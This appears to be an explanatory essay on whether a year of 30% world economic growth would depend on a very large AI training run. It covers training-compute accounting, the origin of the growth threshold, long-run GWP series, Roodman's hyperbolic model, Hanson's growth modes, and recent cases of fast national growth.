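# Training Compute and World Economic Growth: Would a Transformative Growth Regime Require a Very Large Training Run?

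## The question and the quantities in it

Since 1900 gross world product (GWP) has grown by about 3% a year. Some economists and AI researchers argue that artificial intelligence able to do most human work could raise that rate about tenfold. The computation used to train the largest language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry. Forecasters can estimate how much further training runs have to grow before world growth takes off, if they have to grow at all. *Before the first year in which GWP growth exceeds 30%*, a question on Metaculus, a website where members of the public record forecasts, concerns the size of the largest training run up to that year, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP). In mid-2026 the handful of people who had answered put it at a few times 10³⁰ FLOP,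 thousands of times the largest run then known.

The question has an answer only if a year of transformative growth ever comes. Even then, the size of the training run would not show that growth depended on a run that large, and most of the difficulty of the subject lies in determining whether it did.

### World output and how fast it doubles

Gross world product (GWP) is the value, adjusted for inflation, of everything the world produces in a year. *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson, 2021), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, describes two ways to calculate it, either by multiplying the number of people by their average income or by adding up all goods and services, each weighted by its value. The results agree because whatever one person spends becomes somebody's income. GWP can therefore double because there are twice as many people, or because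 the same people make more things or better ones.

In practice, GWP is the output that statistical offices record. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, define output as official figures compiled at least as well as rich countries compile them now, with new kinds of product included. Such figures mostly leave out benefits that nobody pays for, even when those benefits greatly change people's lives.

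Output growing at a steady annual rate g doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years. At 3% that is 0.693 / 0.0296, or about 23 years. At 30% it is 0.693 / 0.262, or about 2.6 years. Output grows nearly fourteenfold in a decade at 30%, an increase that would take almost ninety years at 3%.

Davidson illustrates the pace by imagining two historical changes happening ten times faster. Britain and the United States took from 1880 to 1950 to move their factories and homes to electricity, which would have taken seven years at that speed. The first commercial mobile phone went on sale in 1983 for about $10,000, and by 2021 some 3.5 billion people used smartphones, a change that would have taken four years. Both changes involved a lot of wiring, manufacturing and selling as well as invention, and 30% growth would require all of this work to speed up.

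### Counting computation

A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as one addition or one multiplication. FLOP per second is a different quantity, which measures a chip's speed. A training run is the computation that produces one AI model, and *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) describes training compute as the total number of operations the run takes. Careful estimates for the same model can differ because they follow different counting conventions. Under the rules in Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a combined multiply-and-add counts as two FLOP, and an operation on low-precision numbers counts the same as one on precise numbers. Epoch's main figure covers pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of data, and Epoch lists fine-tuning in a separate column.

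For most language models, training compute is approximately six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of training tokens (fragments of text). Passing one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter.

Epoch AI calculates the training compute of the original 2017 transformer, the design behind today's language models. A forward pass took about 3.1 × 10⁸ FLOP per token, and training took three times that per token. Training ran for 300,000 steps of 25,000 tokens each, for a total of about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. GPT-4 took about three million times as much, roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP according to Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*. The largest run on record in 2026, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5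 × 10²⁶ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate.

These are estimates, since developers seldom publish the figures. Epoch bases its number for GPT-4 on second-hand reports and classes it as an estimate that could be off by a factor of 31 in either direction. There may also be larger training runs than the largest known one. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a guess of 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations for some 2026 models. Such errors matter less here than they would to a regulator enforcing a fixed limit, because serious estimates of the compute that transformative AI needs differ by many factors of ten.

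Inference compute is the computation used to run a model after training. Processing a token takes one forward pass, about a third of the computation it takes in training, but every use of the model requires more. Economic growth comes from use, so inference could easily require more compute in total than training. Erdil and Besiroglu take 10¹⁵ FLOP per second as a best guess for the human brain, or about 3 × 10²² FLOP a year. If an AI worker needed the same, the computation that trained GPT-4 would run about 650 of them for a year, and a billion of them would need 3 × 10³¹ FLOP every year. The brain figure could be wrong by a couple of orders of magnitude. Still, a world with that many AI workers would have enough chips to complete a training run of more than 10³⁰ FLOP in a month, however much compute it had taken to train the first such worker.

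Owners of chips already choose how to divide their computing capacity among different uses. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could repeat GPT-4's training 23 times a month. Microsoft could use that capacity for one very large run, hundreds of experiments, or serving customers. The world's computing stock therefore limits the largest training run but does not determine its size.

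Better algorithms complicate the count further, because they let developers reach the same performance with fewer operations. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying physical compute by the efficiency of the algorithms relative to a base year. If 2026 methods could do with one FLOP what took ten in 2022, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 would count as 10²⁷ FLOP in 2022 terms. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that GPT-4 had between 100,000 and a million times the effective training compute of GPT-2, which came out about four years earlier. Better pretraining algorithms may have contributed a factor of 5 to 50, and the rest came from more physical compute.

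The rate of algorithmic progress is poorly known, and *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year. If a model would take 10³⁰ FLOP to train with today's methods, five years of progress would reduce that to about 4 × 10²⁷ at the lower rate and about 10²¹ at the higher. The second figure is less than a ten-thousandth of the compute used to train GPT-4. That is hard to believe, which suggests that the highest estimates cannot be extrapolated far.

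*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) treats the saving from a new algorithm as a function f(C), where the new method matches the old one's performance at C operations using only C/f(C). If f changes with C, an improvement that cuts compute tenfold in a huge run may cut it much less in a small one. In that case, a figure for effective compute needs a reference scale as well as a base year. The Metaculus question is about physical FLOP, so anyone who answers it is also forecasting how far algorithms will have improved by then.

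### Where the 30% threshold comes from

The threshold comes from a comparison with the Industrial Revolution. Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, wanted a definition of "transformative AI" that would not start arguments about whether a machine can love or have feelings. In a passage that nostramus quotes in another Metaculus question, Cotra notes that GWP growth rose from about 0.1% a year before 1700 to about 1% after 1850. On this definition, transformative AI is software that would bring about a second tenfold acceleration, from today's 2–3% a year to 20–30%. In an interview with Filan (2021), *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Cotra described this as an economy that doubles every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five.

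The analogy with industrialisation preserves the ratio between growth rates, but not the absolute difference. On these figures, industrialisation added less than one percentage point to annual growth, while a step from 3% to 30% would add 27 percentage points. No theory singles out a factor of ten, so the threshold is a convention. It is useful mainly because it is too far above ordinary growth to be confused with a good decade.

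| Annual growth | Doubling time | Where the rate comes up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 690 years | Before 1700, on Cotra's figures |
| 1% | 70 years | After 1850, on Cotra's figures |
| 3% | 23 years | Average since 1900 |
| 19% | 4 years | Paul Christiano's slower doubling |
| 20% | 3.8 years | Lower end of Cotra's range |
| 30% | 2.6 years | Davidson; the Metaculus question |
| 100% | 1 year | Paul Christiano's faster doubling |

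The definitions in use differ in whether the growth must actually happen, as well as in the rate. Cotra's requires only that growth would reach 20–30% a year if people used the software everywhere it was profitable. A model could meet that standard while regulators kept it out of most workplaces and GWP kept growing at 3%. Davidson's "explosive growth" is actual growth of 30% a year, so a world that grew at 25% for decades would fall short of it, even though that rate is within Cotra's range and would transform the world.

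Erdil and Besiroglu adopt Davidson's number but measure it from the previous peak, so growth is explosive in a year when GWP exceeds 130% of its highest earlier level. They do this to exclude recoveries. If a catastrophe cut world output from 100 to 70 and it then bounced back to 95, growth in the recovery year would be 36%, yet the world would be poorer than before the catastrophe. The rule also delays the recognition of explosive growth after a deep slump. If output fell from 100 to 50 and then grew 35% a year, it would pass through 68, 91 and 123 before reaching 166 in the fourth year, the first that counts. The title of Metaculus' *How many FLOP will be used in the largest ML training run*, another version of the question, refers to GWP exceeding "30% of its peak". That happens every ordinary year, so the sensible reading is 130%.

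A single year above the threshold does not necessarily mean a lasting change of regime. Erdil and Besiroglu discuss a burst of automation that raises output sharply and then fades, which would still count under their rule.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a test for a different property, how gradually the change arrives. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year, with an eight-year doubling before a two-year one, and so on. Kokotajlo, who ran the test on historical estimates for the research group AI Impacts, found only two apparent failures, both before 3,000 BC. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that steady technical progress can also fail the test. Suppose the ordinary economy produces 100 and grows at 3% a year, while AI produces 0.5 and grows at a steady tenfold a year.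 Total output in successive years is then about 101, 108, 156 and 609. It nearly quadruples in the last of those years, but no earlier four-year stretch contains a doubling, because AI was too small a part of the total for its growth to show.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects advanced AI to kill everyone, has a more basic objection to measures of this kind. He thinks growth will most likely stay near 5% until the day of the catastrophe. In that case, no growth threshold would detect the catastrophe, and the Metaculus question would never be answered.

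### Four claims about a very large run

Someone who links a very large training run, such as one of 10³⁰ FLOP, to 30% economic growth may be making any of four claims. Precedence means that a run of this size will take place before growth passes 30%. Necessity means that growth cannot pass 30% without such a run. Sufficiency means that the growth will follow once someone has carried out such a run. Affordability means that a world economy still growing at about 3% could pay for it.

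If a very large training run is necessary for 30% growth, the run must come before the growth, provided the growth comes at all. Coming first does not make a run necessary, since any such growth will also come after the first Moon landing, which nobody thinks it required. It would be hard for a run to be sufficient, because it produces only a trained model, which still needs chips to run on, permission to be used and machines to direct. If a run were necessary but an economy growing at 3% could not afford it, the threshold would stay out of reach unless weaker AI first raised output enough to pay for stronger AI.

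Cotra's forecast shows how these claims get mixed. It estimates the computation needed to train one model that would transform the economy if copied and used everywhere, and it uses the date when that computation becomes affordable as a proxy for when transformative AI arrives. Cotra told Filan that this proxy has gaps. Several specialised models might together transform the economy before anyone could train a single general one, which would bring the date forward. Data or training environments might still be missing when the computation becomes affordable, which would push the date back. Cotra also said that the benchmark behind the estimate, a virtual human able to do any remote job, seemed "sufficient if not quite necessary". A forecast of this type therefore relies on when the training run becomes affordable and on a qualified claim that the run would be sufficient. It doesn't claim that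 transformative growth would be impossible without the run.

Precedence and necessity are the two ideas that the Metaculus question makes easiest to confuse. A very large training run can precede rapid growth without being necessary for it. Suppose that in 2030 a laboratory uses 10²⁸ FLOP to train the model that will eventually transform the economy, and that firms then need four years to build the data centres, reorganise their work and install the robots before GWP rises by 30% in a year. If the largest run keeps growing fivefold annually over those four years, whether for better products, for science or because rivals are doing the same, it will be 625 times larger by 2034, at about 6 × 10³⁰ FLOP, even though the growth came from the model trained with 10²⁸.

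A forecaster who expects this should enter 6 × 10³⁰ on Metaculus. A second forecaster should enter the same number if they believe that such growth requires a run at least that large and would follow it almost at once. A worldwide cap on training runs at 10²⁹ FLOP would prevent the boom if the second forecaster is right, but not if the first is.

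## World output since 10,000 BCE: smooth acceleration or separate jumps

All four claims about a very large training run assume that world growth can pass 30% a year. The main historical reason for thinking it can is that growth has risen tenfold more than once. According to *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021), annual growth took thousands of years to climb from 0.03% to 0.3%, but only a few hundred more to reach 3%. If that pattern continued, growth would reach 30% within a few decades.

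If growth speeds up because the economy gets bigger, the same cause may still be at work, and another acceleration would be unsurprising. But the next upheaval might come soon, late or never if farming and industry were separate events with their own causes. The evidence for choosing between these explanations is a series of 36 estimates of world output, and the older ones are largely guesswork.

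### Estimating ancient output

Economists estimate GWP for most of history by multiplying a guess at the number of people by a guess at their average income. David Roodman, a colleague of Davidson's at Open Philanthropy, built the series that most of the recent debate uses. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), he multiplies 4 million people by $400 a year, in 1990 dollars, to get $1.6 billion for 10,000 BCE. The $400 is the economic historian Angus Maddison's figure for bare subsistence. Most people lived close to that level until about 1800, so early growth in output came mainly from population growth. Between 10,000 BCE and 1700, the number of people grew about 150-fold, while income per head grew by only about two-thirds.

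The population figures come mostly from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's 1978 atlas. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) explains that for the period after 200 BCE, McEvedy and Jones added up regional estimates based on records such as Roman and Chinese censuses. For earlier dates, they relied on archaeology and anthropology. They jokingly admit, in a passage quoted in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020), that they occasionally guessed without evidence.

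Maddison supplies income per head for the years 1, 1000 and 1500, and at shorter intervals after that. Roodman fills the gaps before 1500 by assuming that income rose and fell with population. This assumption gets the direction of change wrong for at least one episode, the Black Death. Historians think average incomes in Europe rose afterward because fewer people shared the land, but in Roodman's series world income per head falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400.

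The main alternative series, DeLong (1998), goes back a million years. DeLong estimated incomes from Kremer's population figures. Between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, faster population growth went together with higher income, and DeLong projected that relationship backwards. Roodman doubts that a relationship from the period when people were escaping subsistence holds for the millennia when they remained at that level. Over the first thousand years CE, income per head falls from $467 to $453 in Maddison's series but rises from $404 to $494 in DeLong's. DeLong also added an extra fourfold increase in output between 1800 and 2000 to account for new and better goods that ordinary statistics miss. Roodman makes no such adjustment because goods had also improved before 1800.

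*How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a background report for the longtermism book *What We Owe the Future*, found only these two serious attempts at a long-run series. Both depend on McEvedy and Jones's atlas, which Maddison uses for everything before 1500 and DeLong uses indirectly, through Kremer. Published estimates of world population for the same date rarely differ by more than 30%, but Roodman attributes this to authors copying and adjusting one another's figures.

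HYDE, a historical database for climate modelling, gives margins of error of 1% for the year 2000, 25% for 1700, 75% for the year 1 and 100% for 10,000 BCE. In estimates for still earlier dates, even simple errors can go unnoticed. In 1984 Kenneth Weiss published an estimate of half a million people around 750,000 BCE. Roodman multiplied the inhabited area by the population density, both taken from Weiss's paper, and got 9.65 million. When asked, Weiss readily assumed that the paper contained a mistake.

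The table gives part of Roodman's series, in 1990 dollars. The last column shows the growth rate that Roodman's equation, explained below, gives for an economy of that size.

| Year | People (millions) | Income per head | GWP (billions) | Actual growth a year, up to the next row | Growth a year from Roodman's equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 4 | $400 | $1.6 | 0.03% | 0.02% |
| 1000 BCE | 50 | $444 | $22 | 0.13% | 0.08% |
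| 1 CE | 168 | $467 | $78 | 0.04% | 0.16% |
| 1000 | 265 | $453 | $120 | 0.17% | 0.21% |
| 1500 | 438 | $625 | $274 | 0.19% | 0.33% |
| 1700 | 603 | $658 | $397 | 0.52% | 0.40% |
| 1820 | 1,042 | $712 | $741 | 0.84% | 0.56% |
| 1870 | 1,276 | $884 | $1,128 | 2.1% | 0.71% |
| 1913 | 1,793 | $1,543 | $2,767 | 1.8% | 1.2% |
| 1950 | 2,528 | $2,104 | $5,318 | 4.2% | 1.7% |
| 1990 | 5,269 | $5,149 | $27,133 | 3.5% | 4.1% |
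| 2019 | 7,620 | $9,663 | $73,640 | | 7.1% |

The growth rate rose about a hundredfold over the whole period, and no plausible error in the early figures would eliminate that increase. But the rise was uneven, and on these estimates the world economy grew three times as fast in the last millennium BCE as in the first millennium CE.

### Growth that depends on size

In 1960 the engineers Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published a paper in *Science* about the growth of world population. Their starting point was a peculiarity of exponential growth. If two isolated populations each grow at 1% a year, their total also grows at 1%, so contact between them makes no difference. But people copy one another's inventions, and a larger population has more inventions to copy. They therefore let the growth rate g depend on the size y:

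g = s·y^B

Here s and B are constants. If B is zero, size has no effect on the growth rate, and growth is exponential. If B is above zero, growth is superexponential, because the percentage growth rate rises with size. Strictly, growth is hyperbolic only when B = 1, so that doubling the size doubles the growth rate, but many writers use the word for any B above zero.

If B is above zero, y reaches infinity on a definite date. Von Foerster and colleagues fitted the equation to two thousand years of population figures and announced, evidently as a joke, that the date would be Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

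Kremer explained the equation with two economic assumptions. The first is that population grows until income per head falls back to subsistence, so better technology leads to more people instead of richer ones. The second is that each person has the same chance of inventing something and everyone can use every invention, so the growth rate of technology is proportional to population. Together, these assumptions make the population growth rate proportional to population, which is the case B = 1.

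Kremer tested this on 37 observations going back a million years. Each additional billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more annual growth, and the fitted line passed close to zero growth at zero population, as the theory predicts. When Kremer estimated the exponent from the data instead of assuming it, the estimates ranged from 0.9 to 1.4 depending on the sample and the weighting. Kremer also compared regions that had no contact with one another before 1500. Those with more land, and therefore more people initially, had seen faster technological change.

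Bad data threaten this result less than they seem to. If an early population estimate is too low, growth after that date looks too fast, so random errors make small populations appear to grow quickly, the opposite of what Kremer's theory predicts. McEvedy and Jones, who compiled the atlas, believed that population grew in bursts after great inventions and then levelled off, and they did not build Kremer's theory into their numbers.

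Kremer's tests gave no clear answer on whether industrialisation broke the pattern. A single relationship held before and after 1800 in data up to 1990, but it was possible to find a break at 1800 using data only up to 1960.

### Roodman's equation

Roodman applied the idea to output instead of population, on the grounds that output is a better measure of a society's capacity to innovate, and started in 10,000 BCE, well after the emergence of language. The larger change was in how the model treats chance. Kremer's regression adds a separate random error to the growth of each period. In reality, a plague or a lucky invention changes the size of the economy, which changes growth in every later period. Roodman's equation allows for this:

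dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y) dt + σ·√(Y · Y^(1+B)) dW

Y is GWP, and dY is its change over a very short time dt. The first term is the feedback from size to growth. The second allows for a constant rate of decay or increase, δ. In the last term, dW is a new random shock at every instant, and σ sets how large the shocks are. Roodman chose this form for the random term partly because it makes the equation solvable, and the form may not accurately reflect how random history was.

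Given GWP at one date, the equation gives a probability distribution for GWP at the next. Roodman chose the parameters that make the whole series most likely, calculating the probability of each observation from the one before. The best estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. With GWP in billions of dollars, s is 1.47 × 10⁻⁴, and δ is indistinguishable from zero. Doubling the economy therefore raises its growth rate by a little under half. A version with B above zero fits the series far better than exponential growth.

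Histories simulated with this equation look much like the real one, but their timing varies widely. Of twenty that start with the output of 10,000 BCE, one reaches infinite output by 3000 BCE, and others have still not reached it by 5000 CE. The median date of this explosion is 1527 from that starting point. From the output of 2019, the median is 2047, with a 95% confidence range of 16 years either way, and the chance that no explosion ever comes is about 1 in 10⁶⁹. All these figures assume that the equation is right, and the 16-year range reflects only how precisely the data determine its parameters.

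The median date is sensitive to how Roodman handles recent data. His preferred version uses one observation per decade after 1950, because annual figures contain booms and slumps that soon reverse. Using annual figures moves the date to 2073. Errors in the early estimates matter much less. When Roodman lowered all of those estimates, the oldest by a factor of 2.7, the date moved to 2050, and when he raised them by the same factors, it moved to 2043.

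Roodman does not expect infinite output, because ideas take time to spread and the earth receives only so much energy, and the equation includes neither limit. He takes the infinity as a sign that the world economy is unstable and could leave its present path in either direction. When he extended a related model with several inputs to include natural resources that growth depletes, output took off and then collapsed.

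### Where the equation fails

Roodman tested the model on data it had not been fitted to by refitting it to the data before each date and simulating the next step. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the paths simulated from 1700. Output in 1870 and in 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though each new fit included the fast growth just before. From 1990 onwards, four observations in a row were low. If the equation were right, the percentiles would be scattered evenly, without runs of high or low values. The runs mean that something other than the size of the economy and momentary luck keeps growth high or low for generations.

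The table shows the same failure in another way. The equation predicts growth of 0.7% a year for an economy the size of the world's in 1870, but the world economy grew at 2.1% a year from then until 1913. The equation also predicts that growth would start at 4.1% in 1990 and keep rising, but actual growth averaged 3.5%.

Adding newer data also pushes the forecast later. Roodman reports a median explosion date of 2031 using data through 2000, and 2047 using data through 2019, so the time remaining fell only from 31 years to 28 over those 19 years.

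A version without randomness shows where the problem lies. If g = s·y^B, then the quantity y^(−B) falls by the same amount, s·B, every year. Output becomes infinite when y^(−B) reaches zero, and the time this takes is

y^(−B) / (s·B) = 1 / (B·g)

So the time left depends only on B and today's growth rate. With B at 0.55 and growth at 3%, it is 1/(0.55 × 0.03), or about 61 years. For growth to rise tenfold, y^B must rise tenfold, which requires output to rise by a factor of 10^(1/0.55), or about 66. At 30% growth only 6 years are left, so an economy growing at 3% would take about 55 years to reach 30%.

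Counting 61 years from 2019 gives 2080, more than thirty years after Roodman's date of 2047. For an explosion in 2047, 28 years after 2019, growth in 2019 would have to be 1/(0.55 × 28), or about 6.5%. Roodman's fitted parameters give 7.1% for an economy the size of 2019's, and the random shocks delay the median path by about three years. The forecast therefore starts from an economy growing twice as fast as the real one, which grew about 3.5% a year over the previous decade.

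Davidson's main objection to using the model as a forecast starts from this gap. Output per head in the richest countries has grown at about 2% a year. Going from 2% to 7% multiplies growth by 3.5, and multiplying by 3.5 again gives about 24%, which counts as transformative. In the model, then, half of the doublings between 2% and 24% have already happened. That half would also take longer, since by the formula above growth needs about 30 years to go from 3% to 6%, 15 more to reach 12%, and fewer than 8 more to reach 24%.

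In Davidson's calculations, the unadjusted model's median date for reaching 30% growth is 2043. When Davidson forced the model to start from 3.5% growth in 2020, the date moved to about 2075, and a 2% start moved it to 2110 or later. Davidson does not say that these versions are better, since recent decades may have been unusually slow. But getting a date in the 2040s from the historical record requires assuming that growth is about to return to a curve it left decades ago. Davidson doubts that it will, because the curve reflects a time when more output led to more people, which stopped being the case in the late nineteenth century.

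### History as a few steady modes

The economist Robin Hanson reads the same history as a few long periods of steady growth with transitions between them. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 2000) models world output as a combination of exponential curves, each with its own doubling time. A new way of producing things grows quickly from the beginning, but it starts as such a small part of the economy that it isn't visible in total output until it has caught up with the old economy. Growth then rises to the new rate and stays there.

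Hanson (1998), a draft revised in May 2000, models world output in two ways. The first adds four exponentials. The second combines three using the formula (x^a + y^a)^(1/a), where x is the old economy and y the new one. When a = 1, this is ordinary addition. A large a makes the switch between economies sudden, and a value near zero makes it very slow. In the best fit, a is 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the change from farming to industry.

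| Mode | Doubling time and start, sum of four exponentials | Doubling time and start, three exponentials with adjustable transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years, from 2 million BCE | 224,000 years, from 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 860 years, from 4700 BCE | 909 years, from 4856 BCE |
| Unnamed | 58 years, from 1730 | |
| Industry | 15 years, from 1903 | 6.3 years, from 2020 |

Both versions fit the data closely, with average errors of 1.8% and 1.7%. Hanson's best hyperbolic curve has an error of 10% and goes to infinity in 2004. The lower errors are weaker evidence for the exponentials than they appear, because each of Hanson's versions has eight adjustable parameters and a hyperbolic curve has at most three. The data also go back two million years and include Weiss's faulty figure.

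Prediction is a better test. Hanson refitted the models using only data up to 1900. The sum of four exponentials then implied that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and the three-mode version, which Hanson prefers, implied 22-fold. Output actually grew 37-fold. Like Roodman's equation, the three-mode version has since overpredicted growth. It has the industrial mode overtaking the old one in 2020, when total growth should have been the average of the two rates, or about 5.5% a year. Actual growth was well below that.

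Hanson also considered what another growth mode would look like. In the three-mode version, each new mode doubled output more than a hundred times as fast as the one before. If the next change were of similar size, the economy would double about every two weeks. The date of the change depends on what is assumed to stay constant from mode to mode. Some assumptions gave 2067, 2072, 2075 or 2120, but others that were equally reasonable gave 1976 and 1996. In the sum of four exponentials, the next doubling time could range from a few weeks to four years. A four-year doubling time means growth of 19% a year, so even a new mode might not reach the 30% threshold. Hanson offers these projections only as a weak suggestion, because there are just two or three past transitions to learn from.

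Recent work on productivity, meaning output for a given amount of labour and machinery, also points to breaks. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, found that productivity rises by roughly the same amount each year, not by the same percentage. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, confirmed this across countries and periods with a statistical comparison that favoured the constant-amount model even when it was given low odds at the start. If the yearly gain is constant, the percentage rate slowly falls. Any acceleration must then come from occasional changes in the size of the gain, and Philippon finds such changes in the distant past. This result undercuts the idea that productivity speeds up on its own, but it does not by itself refute Roodman's equation, because GWP also depends on how many people and machines there are.

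### Garfinkel's case and the replies

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, has made the fullest case against hyperbolic growth. He disputes the claim that, until the twentieth century, the growth rate was roughly proportional to the level of output. Everybody agrees that growth rose sharply with the Industrial Revolution, but the hyperbolic account implies that it was also rising throughout the millennia before. Garfinkel fitted the equation to population figures up to 1700 and got a range for the exponent of about −0.2 to 0.5. That range includes zero, which would mean plain exponential growth. Roodman's estimate for population, using data up to 2019, is 0.56, just outside the range. Garfinkel gives his result little weight, however, because the data are too poor to establish either steady growth or acceleration.

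Paul Christiano thinks a cruder comparison is more informative. World output grew about fivefold between the year 1 and 1700. At that rate, it would have grown 13,000-fold over the previous ten thousand years, but the estimates in the table imply a rise of about 50-fold. This suggests that growth sped up between the invention of farming and the Industrial Revolution.

Christiano also points out that the comparison is fragile. If output only doubled between the year 1 and 1500, the same calculation gives a rise of about 100-fold over the earlier period, which is close to the estimates. In the table, output rises 3.5-fold over those fifteen centuries. But if the true figure for the year 1 were 75% higher, which is the limit of HYDE's margin, the increase would be exactly twofold and the earlier rise would be 86-fold instead of 50-fold, so the acceleration would disappear. Whether growth was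 already accelerating before modern times therefore depends heavily on output in the year 1, which nobody knows to within a factor of one and a half.

Garfinkel therefore relies more on what historians know about how people lived. Foraging bands could not accumulate much equipment, because they had to carry it. Farming societies grew by clearing land, breeding better crops and keeping more draught animals. Modern economies have fossil fuels, mass education and organised research, which hardly existed before. Garfinkel finds it easy to believe that each way of life had its own limits on growth and that growth jumped when people overcame them. Radiocarbon dates, which archaeologists use to track ancient population, suggest that growth picked up separately in several regions when intensive farming began there. Some of the growth after 1500 may have been a one-time gain from potatoes and maize,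 which came from the Americas and could feed more people in the Old World.

Christiano replied that a long list of causes is an argument for smooth growth. If many things matter and each changes at its own time, the total changes gradually. A jump requires them all to change together, which needs explaining. Garfinkel answered that they did change together, within a few centuries, and that historians have explanations. In Robert Allen's account, trade raised English wages, and high wages and cheap coal then made it worthwhile to invent labour-saving machines, which set off further invention. Garfinkel conceded that such accounts are never wholly satisfying, and concluded only that separate jumps are at least about as plausible as a noisy hyperbolic curve.

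Roodman objected that Garfinkel had tested the wrong number. Proportional growth means B = 1, but rejecting that value does little to settle whether a growth explosion lies ahead, because any B above zero makes growth accelerate and sends output to infinity. Roodman's own estimate, 0.55, is well below 1. The objection is mathematically correct, but it does not address the data before 1700, where Garfinkel's range for B includes zero and ends just below Roodman's estimates.

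Roodman, who had already found that nineteenth-century growth did not fit the smooth model, conceded that acceleration may come in episodes, and even that all the episodes may be over. But growth that came in episodes in the past will not necessarily stay at 3%. Hanson's growth modes imply that the economy would double in weeks during the next mode, and if the mode after that were faster by a similar factor, it would double within hours. If the modes kept getting shorter, output would reach infinity on a finite date, as it does on the smooth curve.

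### The chance of another acceleration

The disagreement about shape thus matters less for the future than it may seem. The last sixty years need explaining as a pause or a change of regime if growth accelerates smoothly with size, but they are an ordinary stretch between two jumps, or after the last one, if it accelerates in jumps. Christiano's position combines the two views. He thinks acceleration comes more or less at random, with a fair chance of it during each doubling of output. At 3% growth, output will double about three more times before 2100.

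Counting by doublings also gives the recent slowdown more weight. The years from 1960 to 2019 are half a percent of the time since 10,000 BCE, so measured in years they could easily be a blip. But output has doubled only about fifteen and a half times in that period, and three of those doublings came after 1960. Measured in doublings, about a fifth of the record therefore shows no lasting acceleration. Christiano accepts that this should raise the odds of stagnation and sums up the historical evidence as "maybe, maybe not", which is still far from assuming that growth must stay at 3%. Davidson reaches a similar view from the raw data alone. He trusts the steady trend more for the near future and gives the longer record more weight the further ahead he looks.

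None of this evidence can show whether growth depends on a training run of any particular size. The GWP series measures population and income, not computation, and the last two data points in Roodman's preferred version are for 2010 and 2019. The first transformer appeared between those years, and GPT-4 came out after the series ends.

A forecaster could still take a date for 30% growth from the historical models and estimate the largest training run expected by then. If the record kept growing fivefold a year from its 2026 level of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, it would reach about 4 × 10³⁸ FLOP by 2043, the date from Roodman's unadjusted model. Davidson's correction, which changes the model's growth rate for 2020 to 3.5%, delays the date to 2075, when the record would be about 9 × 10⁶⁰ FLOP. That single change raises the estimate by 22 orders of magnitude, and even a correct estimate would show only that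 the run came before the growth.

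## Steady growth since 1900 and during the rise of training compute

Growth has been steady over the period with the best data. Economists usually take the United States to represent the most advanced economies, and Davidson points out that its output per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, enough to make people nearly twenty times richer. Electric power, cars, antibiotics, computers and the internet all spread during those years, but none changed the growth rate for long.

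World output has grown faster because population has grown too and some poorer countries have caught up. In Roodman's series, GWP rose 27-fold between 1913 and 2019, which is 3.1% a year. Income per head contributed about 1.7 percentage points of that, and population about 1.4.

Output per person in rich countries has recently grown by less than 2% a year. According to the International Monetary Fund's *Statistical Appendix* (2026), the data tables behind its April forecasts, output per person in advanced economies grew by only 0.8% a year from 2008 to 2017, a period that includes the financial crisis. The annual figures for 2018 to 2025 average about 1.4%.

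Nobody knows how long growth will stay steady, because its cause is uncertain. The usual explanation is that higher output no longer leads to more people. In *Comments on GWP Growth*, a review of a draft of Davidson's report, the economist Korinek suggests that several unrelated processes may have added up to a constant rate by chance. Korinek would give some weight to continued exponential growth, some to acceleration, and a good deal to the possibility that neither pattern holds. Davidson accepts that all the growth models may leave out something important, and thinks 120 years of steady growth are too few to rule out a later rise in the growth rate.

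### Countries that have grown faster

The best-known cases of fast growth in large countries are Japan in the 1960s and China in the three decades after 1978. Both grew by about 10% a year, which doubles output every seven years. In its best years China reached 14 or 15%. World growth of 30% a year would be about twice as fast as that.

These countries were also catching up. They could buy machines and copy methods that richer countries had already developed, and sell their products to those countries. The world economy has no richer economy to copy or export to. China's growth slowed as it closed the gap, falling to 5% by 2025.

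A few small economies have grown by more than 30% in a year. Guyana began pumping offshore oil at the end of 2019, and the IMF records growth of 43.5% in 2020, 63.3% in 2022, 33.8% in 2023 and 43.8% in 2024. Guyana's output in 2025 was about six and a half times its 2019 level. Foreign companies brought the equipment and foreign customers bought the oil, so the case mainly shows how fast output can rise when an economy receives outside capital that is huge relative to its size. The IMF expects Guyana to grow by 1.1% in 2031.

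Other cases are recoveries. Macao's economy grew 75.3% in 2023, after the pandemic had closed it to visitors, but was still about a fifth smaller than in 2019. The Maldives grew 37.5% in 2021 after shrinking 32.9% the year before. Neither would count as explosive growth under Erdil and Besiroglu's rule, which measures growth from the previous peak.

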